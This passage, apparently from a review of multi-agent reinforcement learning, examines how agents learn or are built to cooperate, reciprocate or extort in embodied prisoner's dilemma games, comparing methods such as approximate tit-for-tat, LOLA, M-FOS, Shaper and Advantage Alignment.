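The two-player test also contains more partners that reward cooperation. Over 50 idealised encounters per scenario, always cooperating would average about 89 points across the ten scenarios, always defecting about 93, and tit-for-tat about 118. These figures assume that scenario 0 uses its cooperator and its defector equally often, and they ignore the noise in scenario 9. Always cooperating and always defecting score so similarly that a small difference in skill, or in how the scores are normalised, could put an unconditional cooperator ahead. Agents trained on shared reward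 could therefore lead either because they reciprocate or because they cooperate with everyone.

There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. When a pair trains on its average reward, the payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 2.5 |
| Agent defects | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperation now earns more whatever the partner does, so the agent no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma in training. It has a strong reason to cooperate even with a defector, because the defector's 5 points count towards the agent's own reward. Retaliating would lower the average payoff from 2.5 to 1. An agent that learns perfectly from these payoffs will let itself be exploited, unless retaliation would make its partner cooperate later.

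Training on shared reward is still a legitimate choice, since the test gives each agent its own reward. Leibo and colleagues found that, on average across the games they examined, the unfamiliar partners received more reward alongside agents trained this way. But these agents' cooperation in training doesn't show that self-interested learners can overcome the dilemma, because sharing the reward removes it. Shared reward also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since none of the agents in the 2022 Coin Game learned to cooperate.

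### Results since 2022

Newer baselines for the spatial game seem scarce. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma as one of six training games. It evaluates some of the trained agents alongside teammates with pre-trained policies, so its results measure something different from the ten standard scenarios.

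*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports a result under the name of the two-player Melting Pot game, but its agents played a plain repeated prisoner's dilemma with no map or resources, because the researchers couldn't run the Melting Pot game on their system. They trained independent agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and also tried three other methods. All 25 runs of each method ended in mutual defection. In some runs, the agents cooperated briefly near the start, while they were still acting almost at random, and then cooperation declined.

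The gradient calculation predicts this pattern, which recurred in all 100 runs. The researchers describe the substitute game as short and without memory or communication, and consider the result uninformative for the question they were studying. The agents had no way to reciprocate, so the result confirms that ordinary learners defect under that condition. It can't serve as a baseline for the spatial game, where an agent can watch its partner and may remember earlier encounters.

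## Training agents to reciprocate

Ordinary learning agents rarely learn to reciprocate, so some researchers build part of the behaviour in. They may write the rule for switching between cooperation and defection themselves, or give the agent extra reward for being as cooperative as its partner. To interpret the agent's cooperation, a tester needs to know how much of it the agent learned and how much its designer built in.

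### Approximate tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move, but a partner in a spatial game makes hundreds of small moves, few of which are clearly cooperation or defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by estimating how much the partner gains from each move. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

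1. Two agents train together to maximise their combined reward, which produces a cooperative policy. Two more train on their own rewards, which produces a selfish one.
2. In play, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. If its partner makes a move that the cooperative policy wouldn't have made, the agent simulates the game from that point many times. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one.
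3. The difference in the partner's average reward is what it gained by deviating. The agent adds this to a running total.
4. Once the total passes a set tolerance, the agent clears it and plays the selfish policy for k steps, then returns to cooperating. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained.

Suppose that the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the partner defects at one encounter, gaining 2. If both players defect during the punishment, the partner then loses 2 at each encounter. With encounters 40 steps apart and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, those losses add up like this:

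| Encounters punished | Partner's discounted loss | More than the gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | No |
| 2 | 2.23 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.83 | Yes |

Two encounters are enough. If encounters were 80 steps apart, no value of k would work, since even grim trigger can't deter defection at that distance. To leave a margin, Lerer and Peysakhovich multiply the gain by a factor above 1 before choosing k. (They print the inequality for k with its sign reversed, but their proof has it the right way round.)

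The agent was tested in the Coin Game on a 5 × 5 grid. The table gives the average points each strategy on the left earned against each partner.

| Strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays approximate tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Partners of the approximate tit-for-tat agent earned about twice as much by cooperating as by defecting. But the agent lost 14 points to a partner that defected, because it tried cooperating again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last.

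They also tested a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. These results are harder to interpret because the summary and the full results disagree. In the summary, a player paired with approximate tit-for-tat did 2.5 points better by cooperating than by defecting, but in the full results that player scored −4 either way.

In an embodied matrix game, an agent using this method could respond before an encounter. Suppose two players in the 2022 Melting Pot game each hold six cooperate resources and one defect resource. If one of them picks up another defect resource, its expected reward at the encounter rises from 2.84 to 3.04, so the other could immediately add 0.20 to its running total. To do so, it would need to see its partner collect the resource, know the partner's rewards and have a simulator of the game.

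### Cooperating by degrees

Wang and colleagues gave their agent a continuous range of policies. They trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then mixed their action probabilities. At a cooperation degree of 0.7, the cooperative policy has a weight of 70% and the selfish one 30%. The degrees only rank the policies, so 0.6 isn't necessarily twice as cooperative as 0.3. A mixture might also behave strangely in an embodied matrix game, for example by walking back and forth between green and red resources.

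Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate, from observations of the game, how cooperative an agent's partner is. They trained it only on fully cooperative and fully selfish play, but its estimates for mixtures of the two rose almost linearly with the true values. The agent smooths these estimates over time and then cooperates slightly more than its partner does.

Without that small bonus, two agents that started out selfish could keep matching each other's selfishness forever. If each agent matched its partner's latest degree of cooperation and added a bonus of 0.05, both would reach full cooperation after 20 updates. A partner that always defected would never receive a degree of cooperation above 0.05.

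The researchers used two games. In Fruit Gathering, a version of the Gathering game, players can fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove a rival for 20 steps. In Apple-Pear, each player earns 1 for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 every step. A player cooperates by leaving its partner's preferred fruit alone. Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation in both games from every combination of cooperative and selfish starting policies. This took longer in Fruit Gathering, where the main sign of cooperation is not firing the beam.

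Wang and colleagues also paired the agent with a partner that switched between the cooperative and selfish policies. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. These comparisons don't show whether the agent itself would have earned more by always defecting. They are also weak evidence of how the agent would do with unfamiliar partners, because the detector had trained on the same two policies. Even with these familiar policies, the detector became less accurate when the partner switched often.

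### Paying an agent to match its partner

Eccles and colleagues changed the agent's reward instead of writing a switching rule. Their "imitator" trains beside an ordinary selfish learner, the "innovator". The imitator receives the game's reward minus a penalty proportional to

(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N measures how helpful a player has recently been. In one version, the researchers define N by hand. In the other, a network learns to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected future return. N is the sum of these effects, with less weight on older actions. In the Coin Game, the network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the imitator's coins and about zero to everything else, so it had learned to identify defection.

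The imitator is more forgiving when past defections fade from N faster. Suppose that each defection counts as −1 and that its weight is multiplied by λ at each later encounter. If the innovator defects once and then cooperates, its N is −λ. If the imitator cooperates at that second encounter, its own N is 0 and the penalty is λ². If it retaliates, its N is −1 and the penalty is (1 − λ)². Retaliating therefore gives the smaller penalty only when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.8, the penalties are 0.64 for cooperating and 0.04 for retaliating, while at λ = 0.3 they are 0.09 and 0.49.

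In the two-player Coin Game, pairs with an imitator earned more than selfish pairs and took fewer of each other's coins, but they didn't reach the nearly perfect cooperation of approximate tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think approximate tit-for-tat did better because it switches sharply between two policies, which gives a learning partner a clearer signal.

They also tested groups of one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically cleaned the river and several imitators joined it, so the group collected many more apples than a selfish group. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Selfish groups stripped the map so quickly that they picked the average apple a tenth of the way into the episode, compared with halfway for a steady harvest. Groups with imitators also did this early in training but later recovered.

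The innovator strongly influenced the imitators in Cleanup, which suggests that they were responding to it. Further evidence comes from an ablation that removed the penalty for unequal helpfulness. Imitators that only copied the innovator's general policy did no better than selfish agents. Copying a policy over many episodes doesn't make an agent respond to what its partner does within an episode, and only that kind of response gives the innovator a reason to cooperate.

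### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Approximate tit-for-tat requires the partner's rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, try to do without them. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It then uses its own value function, Q, to estimate how good the outcome is for the partner by swapping the two players' actions:

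cooperative value = own value + α × value with the players swapped.

A minus sign in place of the plus gives a hostile policy, which tries to lower the partner's reward.

In a single round with the usual payoffs and α = 1, the cooperative value is the sum of the two players' payoffs, so cooperation is better whatever the partner does. The same is true when agents train on shared reward, but this agent never observes its partner's reward. The method assumes that the game works in much the same way for both players, but Morri and colleagues found that it still produced cooperation when the players' payoffs differed in size but ranked in the same order.

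An agent that always follows the cooperative value is easy to exploit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, it averaged 0.7 a round while a PPO learner averaged 3.7. The full method therefore adds a switching rule based on the one in approximate tit-for-tat. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's actions are for it than a cooperator's would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps. The designer chooses both the threshold and the number of steps.

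With this rule, the agent and a PPO learner together earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. The result was the same whether the agent had finished training beforehand or was still learning. The method also raised total rewards in a repeated Stag Hunt and in the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players choose numbers and whoever picks the lower one earns a bonus.

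The evidence from the spatial game is much weaker. CleanUp-Lite is a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 × 5 grid, in which players can zap each other. Pairs of PPO learners had a total reward of 14 ± 5. Pairing a PPO learner with the switching agent gave 16 ± 2, and pairing it with the agent that always followed the cooperative value gave 18 ± 5. With five runs and so much overlap, it isn't clear that either agent helped. The switching agent also attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents trained together.

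In the matrix games, the pre-trained agent faced a partner it hadn't trained with, but that partner was always a PPO learner, which could adapt to the agent over many episodes. Morri and colleagues didn't report tests against held-out scripted partners such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so the results don't show how the agent would treat an unfamiliar partner in a single episode.

### Changing rewards through fairness and incentives

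Some methods change rewards so that agents have less reason to defect. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents report their rewards to one another and exchange the differences. If one player repeatedly defects against a cooperator, the exchange in effect swaps T and S, so the defector receives 0 and the cooperator 5. Cooperation then yields a higher reward whatever the partner does, as long as the agents report truthfully. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), agents receive rewards for their own return, their partner's return and equality. In a two-player Cleanup game, both agents cleaned the river in nine of ten runs, whereas selfish agents always left the cleaning to one player. However, Wei and colleagues' agents tended not to punish free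 riders.

Agents trained in these ways may cooperate without reciprocating. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes a more direct approach, which rewards an agent for helping a partner that has raised the agent's expected return and for harming one that has lowered it. This is also a form of opponent shaping, because it is meant to change what the partner learns.

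### Misread intentions, noise and retaliation

A reciprocating agent can misjudge whether its partner has defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich also built a grim-trigger agent, which defected forever once its partner made any move that the cooperative policy wouldn't have made. Against an unconditional cooperator in the Coin Game, it earned 109 points, the same as an agent that always defected. Two copies of it earned only 2 points each, because a player can walk to a coin in many harmless ways and the agent mistook these for defection almost immediately. Approximate tit-for-tat avoids the problem because a harmless detour doesn't increase the partner's reward.

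Approximate tit-for-tat measures the partner's gain, so it wouldn't count a harmful action as a defection if the partner gained nothing from it. In Melting Pot, for example, a partner could shoot the green resources just to keep the agent from collecting them. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation measures the agent's own loss, so it could respond to the shooting, but it could also punish a partner for a clumsy move that hurt both players.

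Small errors add up over a long episode. Suppose each estimate of the partner's gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent starts punishing when the total of these estimates reaches 1. Even if the partner never gains anything, errors alone have about a 30% chance of triggering a punishment within 100 estimates, and about an 80% chance within 2,000. A higher tolerance reduces false alarms but lets the partner gain more before the agent punishes it. Longer punishments deter more strongly but make each false alarm more harmful.

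Two copies of approximate tit-for-tat can also get stuck retaliating against each other, because each counts the other's punishment as a new defection. In this example from the ordinary repeated game, each agent punishes a defection for two rounds, and agent A defects by mistake in round 1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | D | C | D | D | C | D | D |
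| Agent B | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |

The pattern from rounds 2 to 4 repeats until the match ends or another mistake breaks it, and each agent averages 2 points a round instead of 3. A tolerance above 2 would prevent this by leaving a single defection unpunished. A rule that an agent shouldn't punish retaliation for its own defection would also prevent it. In the Coin Game, such cycles must have been rare or short, since two copies earned 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators.

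### Whether reward alone produces reciprocity

One objection to all these experiments is that they show reciprocity works, but not that agents will learn it from the game's reward. The table lists separately what each agent learns and what its designer supplies.

| Method | Learned | Supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate tit-for-tat | How to cooperate and how to defect | The switching rule, the tolerance, a simulator and the partner's rewards |
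| Cooperating by degrees | Two policies and a way to recognise cooperation | The rule for matching the partner, and the bonus |
| Matching helpfulness | How to match the partner and, in one version, what counts as helpful | The reward for matching, and the rate of forgetting |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Two policies and a model of the partner | The switching rule, its threshold and the length of punishment |

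Lerer and Peysakhovich's own work supports the objection. They trained ordinary policy-gradient agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 5% chance of ending after each round. The agents could see both players' last moves and started as if both had just cooperated. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, and the matches were long enough for it to sustain cooperation. Yet they cooperated reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the partner did.

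Wang and colleagues suggest a reply by distinguishing how selfish learners behave from how an agent should learn. Someone building an agent can choose its learning rule, and even a naive learner reflects its designer's choices about memory, observations and the discount factor. There can also be a selfish reason to build a reciprocator. In another Coin Game experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner alongside an agent with a fixed strategy. The learner took coins of both colours when the fixed agent always cooperated or always defected, but learned to cooperate when it played approximate tit-for-tat. As a result, the fixed agent earned more with approximate tit-for-tat than by always defecting.

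This reply justifies building reciprocity into an agent, but the objection still applies to claims about what reward alone produces. The selfish learner is better evidence on that question than the reciprocator, because it learned to cooperate from its own reward. But it did so only with a partner that already reciprocated, and it may not have learned to reciprocate. Eccles and colleagues found some reason to doubt that it had. When they took an innovator that had learned to clean the river and continued training it with copies of itself instead of imitators, the copies soon became more selfish. Researchers could test whether a learner like this retaliates or keeps cooperating by making its partner defect at randomly chosen encounters.

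## Training agents to influence partners that learn

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment, a selfish learner came to cooperate because its partner's fixed strategy made cooperation worthwhile. That strategy shared the gains equally, but another strategy could take most of the gains and leave the learner just enough to keep it cooperating. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to influence its partner while the partner is still learning.

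### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, the player only needs to remember the previous round. An extortionate strategy enforces

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P),

where s₁ is the extorter's average payoff, s₂ is its partner's, and χ is a number above 1 that the extorter chooses. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the following strategy enforces the relation for χ = 3:

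| Previous round (extorter, partner) | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 |
| C, D | 1/2 |
| D, C | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 |

To see why it works, write x_CC, x_CD, x_DC and x_DD for the fractions of rounds that end in each outcome. Over a long match, the extorter's rate of cooperation is the same whether we start counting at the first round or the second, so

x_CC + x_CD = (11/13)x_CC + (1/2)x_CD + (7/26)x_DC.

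This simplifies to −4x_CC − 13x_CD + 7x_DC = 0. The left side equals (s₁ − 1) − 3(s₂ − 1), because a round of mutual cooperation adds 2 − 6 = −4, and the other outcomes add −13, 7 and 0. The partner's strategy doesn't appear in the calculation.

The next table shows what happens when the partner cooperates with a fixed probability.

| Partner's probability of cooperating | Partner's average payoff | Extorter's average payoff |
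|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 0.75 | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own return will move down the table until it always cooperates. It then earns 1.91, the most it can get against the extorter, although two cooperators would get 3 each. According to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, an extorter never earns less than its partner, and at χ = 1 the strategy becomes tit-for-tat.

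People can also learn to give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human players faced computer programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives. But a partner that understands the situation can refuse. Always defecting lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73, so an extorter that is also learning may have to offer better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" partners can foster fairness.

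The strategy also applies to the embodied game, where payoffs are averages over the same four outcomes, weighted by the players' shares of resources. Suppose both players held six cooperate resources and one defect resource at the last encounter. The extorter's rule requires a cooperate share of 0.72 at the next one, which five cooperate and two defect resources nearly match. The extorter also needs to know its partner's share, which it can work out from its own reward.

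### LOLA: looking one update ahead

An extorter's designer works out the strategy in advance. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a way for an agent to learn such strategies itself.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent's and the partner's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive partner changes its parameters by Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is its step size. An ordinary learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the partner as it is now. LOLA maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner's next update. This adds a shaping term to the agent's gradient:

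η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first derivative measures how much the agent gains when the partner's behaviour changes, and the second measures how much the agent can change the direction in which the partner learns.

For example, suppose both players cooperate half the time and the agent can change only its own probability of cooperating, p. The partner gains 1 + p by defecting, so a more cooperative agent makes defection more tempting. The agent gains 4 − p when its partner cooperates. The shaping term is therefore −η(4 − p) = −3.5η, so LOLA pushes the agent towards defection even harder than ordinary learning does.

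Now suppose the agent can change its responsiveness, r, which is how much more often it cooperates after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Raising r makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner, by 3.5g per unit of r, where g is the discount factor per encounter. At g = 0.67, the shaping term is η × 3.5 × 0.67 × 3.5, or about 8.2η, which is now positive, so the agent learns to reciprocate. An ordinary learner would have no incentive to raise r, because changing r alone doesn't alter its return against a partner that currently ignores its actions.

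In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-ran LOLA in the ordinary repeated game. With payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, LOLA scored −1.04 and naive learners scored −1.98, close to the original results of −1.06 and −1.98. These are probably self-play scores. If so, LOLA learners cooperated with each other and naive learners defected. In a separate test with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a LOLA agent averaged 2.90 against a naive learner, which averaged 2.60, nearly as much as the 3 it would have received under mutual cooperation.

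LOLA makes strong assumptions. The agent needs to know its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, though one version, which Lee and colleagues used in the second test, estimates the partner's policy from its actions. LOLA also looks only one update ahead and assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) lists three later corrections. SOS (2019) guarantees more stable learning, COLA (2022) accounts for both players shaping each other, and POLA (2022) makes the result independent of how a network encodes its policy.

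### M-FOS and the Good Shepherd: the partner's training as one long game

Looking further ahead with LOLA means differentiating through many updates, which quickly becomes impractical. Two methods from 2022 avoid this by treating the partner's whole course of learning as a single game. In M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), by Chris Lu and colleagues, each move in this longer game is a choice of policy for the next episode. The partner updates after each episode, and the agent's score is its total return over all episodes. The agent plays this longer game many times with new partners and learns by trial and error which sequences of policies score highest.

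M-FOS doesn't need a formula for how the partner learns, but in the matrix games it observes both players' policies, as Lee and colleagues point out. It also needs two networks, one to play the game and one to direct the first from episode to episode.

The Good Shepherd, by Jan Balaguer and colleagues, uses one network without memory. Like Press and Dyson's extorter, the network keeps its policy fixed while the partner learns. The policy changes only before the next run with a new partner.

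### How Shaper works

Khan and colleagues combined features of both methods in Shaper, which has a single recurrent network. In their spatial game, training proceeds as follows:

1. A trial begins with a new, untrained partner, and Shaper's memory is blank.
2. The two play an episode of 128 steps.
3. The partner updates its own network by PPO, the policy-gradient method that served as a baseline earlier. Shaper's weights stay fixed, but it keeps its memory.
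4. After 500 episodes the trial ends, and Shaper's score is the reward it has earned in all of them.
5. The training algorithm adjusts Shaper's weights to raise that score, and a new trial begins.

The agent differs from an ordinary recurrent agent mainly in step 3, where it keeps its memory instead of starting the next episode afresh. Khan and colleagues call what happened earlier in the current episode "history" and what happened in earlier episodes of the trial "context". An agent can use history to punish a defection and context to notice how its partner is changing as it learns.

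The partner learns from many copies of the game at once, while each copy of Shaper's memory records only one of them. Khan and colleagues therefore mixed each memory with the average of all the memories. This made little difference to Shaper, though it helped M-FOS learn faster in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

An evolution strategies algorithm adjusts the network's weights. In each generation, it makes 1,000 slightly different copies of the network, runs a trial with each, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored best. It uses only one score from each trial, so it doesn't have to work out which of the 64,000 steps changed the partner's behaviour. This requires a lot of play, with at least 64 billion steps for a thousand generations. Training took about five days on eight GPUs.

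Two experiments tested the value of memory, both in ordinary matrix games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, the partner stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper detected this and began defecting, whether the partner's final policy was to cooperate or to defect. It averaged −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. This was the closest the study came to testing Shaper with a scripted partner, and it showed that Shaper exploits a partner that has settled on cooperating.

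The second experiment used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When episodes lasted two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 a round, but a version that forgot everything between episodes won nothing. When episodes lasted 100 rounds, both versions won 0.5 a round, because a long episode has enough history to show how the partner is playing.

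### Results in the ordinary game

Khan and colleagues also trained Shaper, M-FOS and the Good Shepherd to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with naive learners. The table shows their results beside those of Lee and colleagues, who used different payoffs. Each cell gives the agent's average payoff per round, followed by its naive partner's.

| Agent | Khan and colleagues (T, R, P, S = 0, −1, −2, −3) | Lee and colleagues (T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0) |
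|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | – |
| LOLA with an estimated partner | – | 2.90, 2.60 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | – |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.88, 1.08 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 3.53, 1.57 |
| DUOS | – | 3.96, 0.90 |

DUOS is Lee and colleagues' own method. It trains a network to decide, after each match, how the agent should change its policy, using only the agent's own experience and payoffs. (Shaper fell slightly short of their reproduction target in this game, so its figures in the last column may understate what it can do.)

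Khan and colleagues call the shaping agents' policies extortion-like, but some of these results are worse for the partner than extortion. A player who always defects gets at least P. Shaper's partner earned −2.8 when always defecting would have earned it at least −2, and DUOS's partner earned 0.90 when it could have had at least 1. Cooperating was a poor reply, so these agents did not meet the strict definition of extortion. They exploited the way their partner learned: a naive learner improves its return against the policy it has just faced, and the agent can change that policy after the learner has adapted to it.

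Lee and colleagues tested this explanation. By the end of a run with DUOS, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When they repeated the runs with DUOS playing its final policy from the beginning, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The final policy couldn't have produced the cooperation in the original runs, which depended on how DUOS changed during the run. The same check would work in the spatial game, as long as the tester also froze any memory the agent carries between episodes.

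### Results in the spatial game

"IPD in the Matrix", Khan and colleagues' version of the embodied game, takes place on an 8 × 8 grid without walls. Each player sees the other's inventory during the five-step pause after each encounter, so Shaper doesn't have to infer its partner's exact mix.

The table gives average reward per episode for each agent and its naive partner, in this game and in the Coin Game. The "experienced naive learner" had finished training with another naive learner and then stayed fixed while a new partner learned.

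| Agent | Spatial game: agent | Spatial game: partner | Coin Game: agent | Coin Game: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 | 4.6 | −3.4 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| M-FOS, trained by PPO | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 | 5.4 | −4.2 |
| Experienced naive learner | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Two naive learners | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

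In the spatial game, Shaper and its partner each earned four times as much as a naive learner. Experience alone doesn't explain these higher returns, because the experienced naive learner earned only 6.3. The training algorithm mattered at least as much as the design of the agent. Changing from PPO to evolution strategies doubled M-FOS's return, from 7.4 to 15.5, and replacing M-FOS with Shaper added another 7 points.

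The comparison between Shaper and the Good Shepherd doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because their networks also differ in size. Shaper's has 21,896 parameters in this game, and the Good Shepherd's has 3,892.

The reported spread also has problems. Khan and colleagues give averages and standard deviations over 100 seeds, with medians in an appendix. For M-FOS with evolution strategies, the agent's mean score is 15.5, with a median of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The mean and median of a set of numbers can't be more than one standard deviation apart, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different runs. Shaper's median scores, 22.3 and 22.0, are close to its means. The 100 seeds probably vary the partner rather than the trained agent, since training 100 agents at five days each would have taken far more computing than the researchers describe. If so, the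 averages are little help in judging whether a second training run would produce a similar Shaper.

### How Shaper influenced its partner

During roughly the first 20 episodes of a trial, Shaper, the agent mentioned earlier, took most of the defect resources before its partner could. Its inexperienced partner received some reward for holding the cooperate resources that remained, and learned to collect more of them. Khan and colleagues report that cooperate resources eventually made up about 40% of what Shaper collected and 60% of what its partner collected, compared with about 10% for two naive learners.

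These percentages don't fit the returns very well, since the player with the larger share of defect resources should earn more. Khan and colleagues don't give the payoff matrix for the spatial game, but if the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, shares of 40% and 60% would put Shaper about 10 points ahead per episode, and it was only 1 point ahead. For M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, the partner was about 8 points ahead, so the influencing agent must have been more cooperative than its partner.

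More cooperation can't account for the whole improvement either. If R is 3 and P is 1, as in both Melting Pot releases, a pair that switched from always defecting to always cooperating would triple its return. The return with Shaper nearly quadrupled, so the players must also have met more often.

Khan and colleagues also had the trained agents play one another with their weights fixed. Two Shapers earned 16.5 each. Shaper earned 28.6 with the Good Shepherd, which earned 20.2, but only 7.3 with M-FOS, which earned 5.1. Two Good Shepherds earned nothing, which suggests that they never had an encounter. An agent that had learned a general form of reciprocity should have earned more similar returns with these different partners.

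### Mutual gain in one game, exploitation in another

Shaper's objective in both games was its own total reward over a trial. This objective does not include the partner's reward, so the partner benefits only where helping it also helps Shaper.

Part of the difference comes from the rules. In the spatial game, Shaper earns nothing without an encounter, and an encounter requires a partner that has learned to collect resources. Khan and colleagues note that this gives a shaping agent a reason to speed up its partner's learning. In the Coin Game, a player can collect coins by itself and mainly needs its partner to leave coins of the player's colour alone. If Shaper and its partner each collect 4.6 coins per episode, and the partner takes only coins of its own colour, Shaper keeps all 4.6 points. But if four of the coins Shaper takes are the partner's colour, the partner loses 8 points and ends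 up at −3.4.

In the Coin Game, the partner still did badly after longer training. When Khan and colleagues let it keep learning for 5,000 episodes, Shaper earned 5.2 and the partner earned −4.8. In the spatial game, Shaper earned 21.9 and the partner earned 22.4 after 1,000 episodes.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because defecting against a cooperator still earns more than mutual cooperation at each encounter in the spatial game. Shaper may have learned to cooperate for mutual gain there because sustained exploitation was too difficult to learn. It did learn to exploit its partner in the ordinary game, where defecting takes a single action. An experimenter could test this explanation by running the usual payoff check on the same map. If a defector paired with a cooperator earns much more than 22.4, Shaper could have gained from exploitation but failed to learn it, and a more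 capable version might exploit its partner.

The results for M-FOS are another reason not to label a method by its result in one game. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues' version of M-FOS gave both players positive returns, 3.1 and 2.3. In Lee and colleagues' version of the game, M-FOS earned 0.41 per step while its naive partner lost 0.45. They used a different action set and much shorter runs, and they describe their M-FOS as stronger than the published one. So even in a single game, whether M-FOS appears to cooperate or exploit can depend on how well it is trained.

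A useful baseline for a learning partner's return is what it would earn with another naive learner. Compared with that baseline, Shaper's partner earned about 16 points more per episode in the spatial game and nearly 4 points less in the Coin Game.

### Advantage Alignment and larger games

Shaper's spatial game is small, and its training requires a simulated partner that learns from scratch in every trial. Duque and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, which changes one quantity in ordinary policy-gradient training. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected from that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t with

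A₁(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂(t),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. With more players, the formula adds up the advantages of all the others, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out.

Suppose that an action costs the agent 0.5 and benefits its partner by 1, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9. If things have gone well for the agent and its past advantages total 2, the new value is −0.5 + 0.27 × 2 = 0.04, and training makes the helpful action slightly more likely. If they total −2, the value is −1.04, and training makes the action much less likely. The formula makes helping more likely after good treatment and less likely after bad treatment, so the designer builds in something close to reciprocity. Duque and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the partner chooses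 each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value to the partner. They also prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages.

During training, the method needs the partner's rewards to estimate the partner's advantages. Afterwards the agent plays a fixed policy and needs neither. This makes it easier to test on unfamiliar partners than a method such as M-FOS, whose effect depends on the partner continuing to learn.

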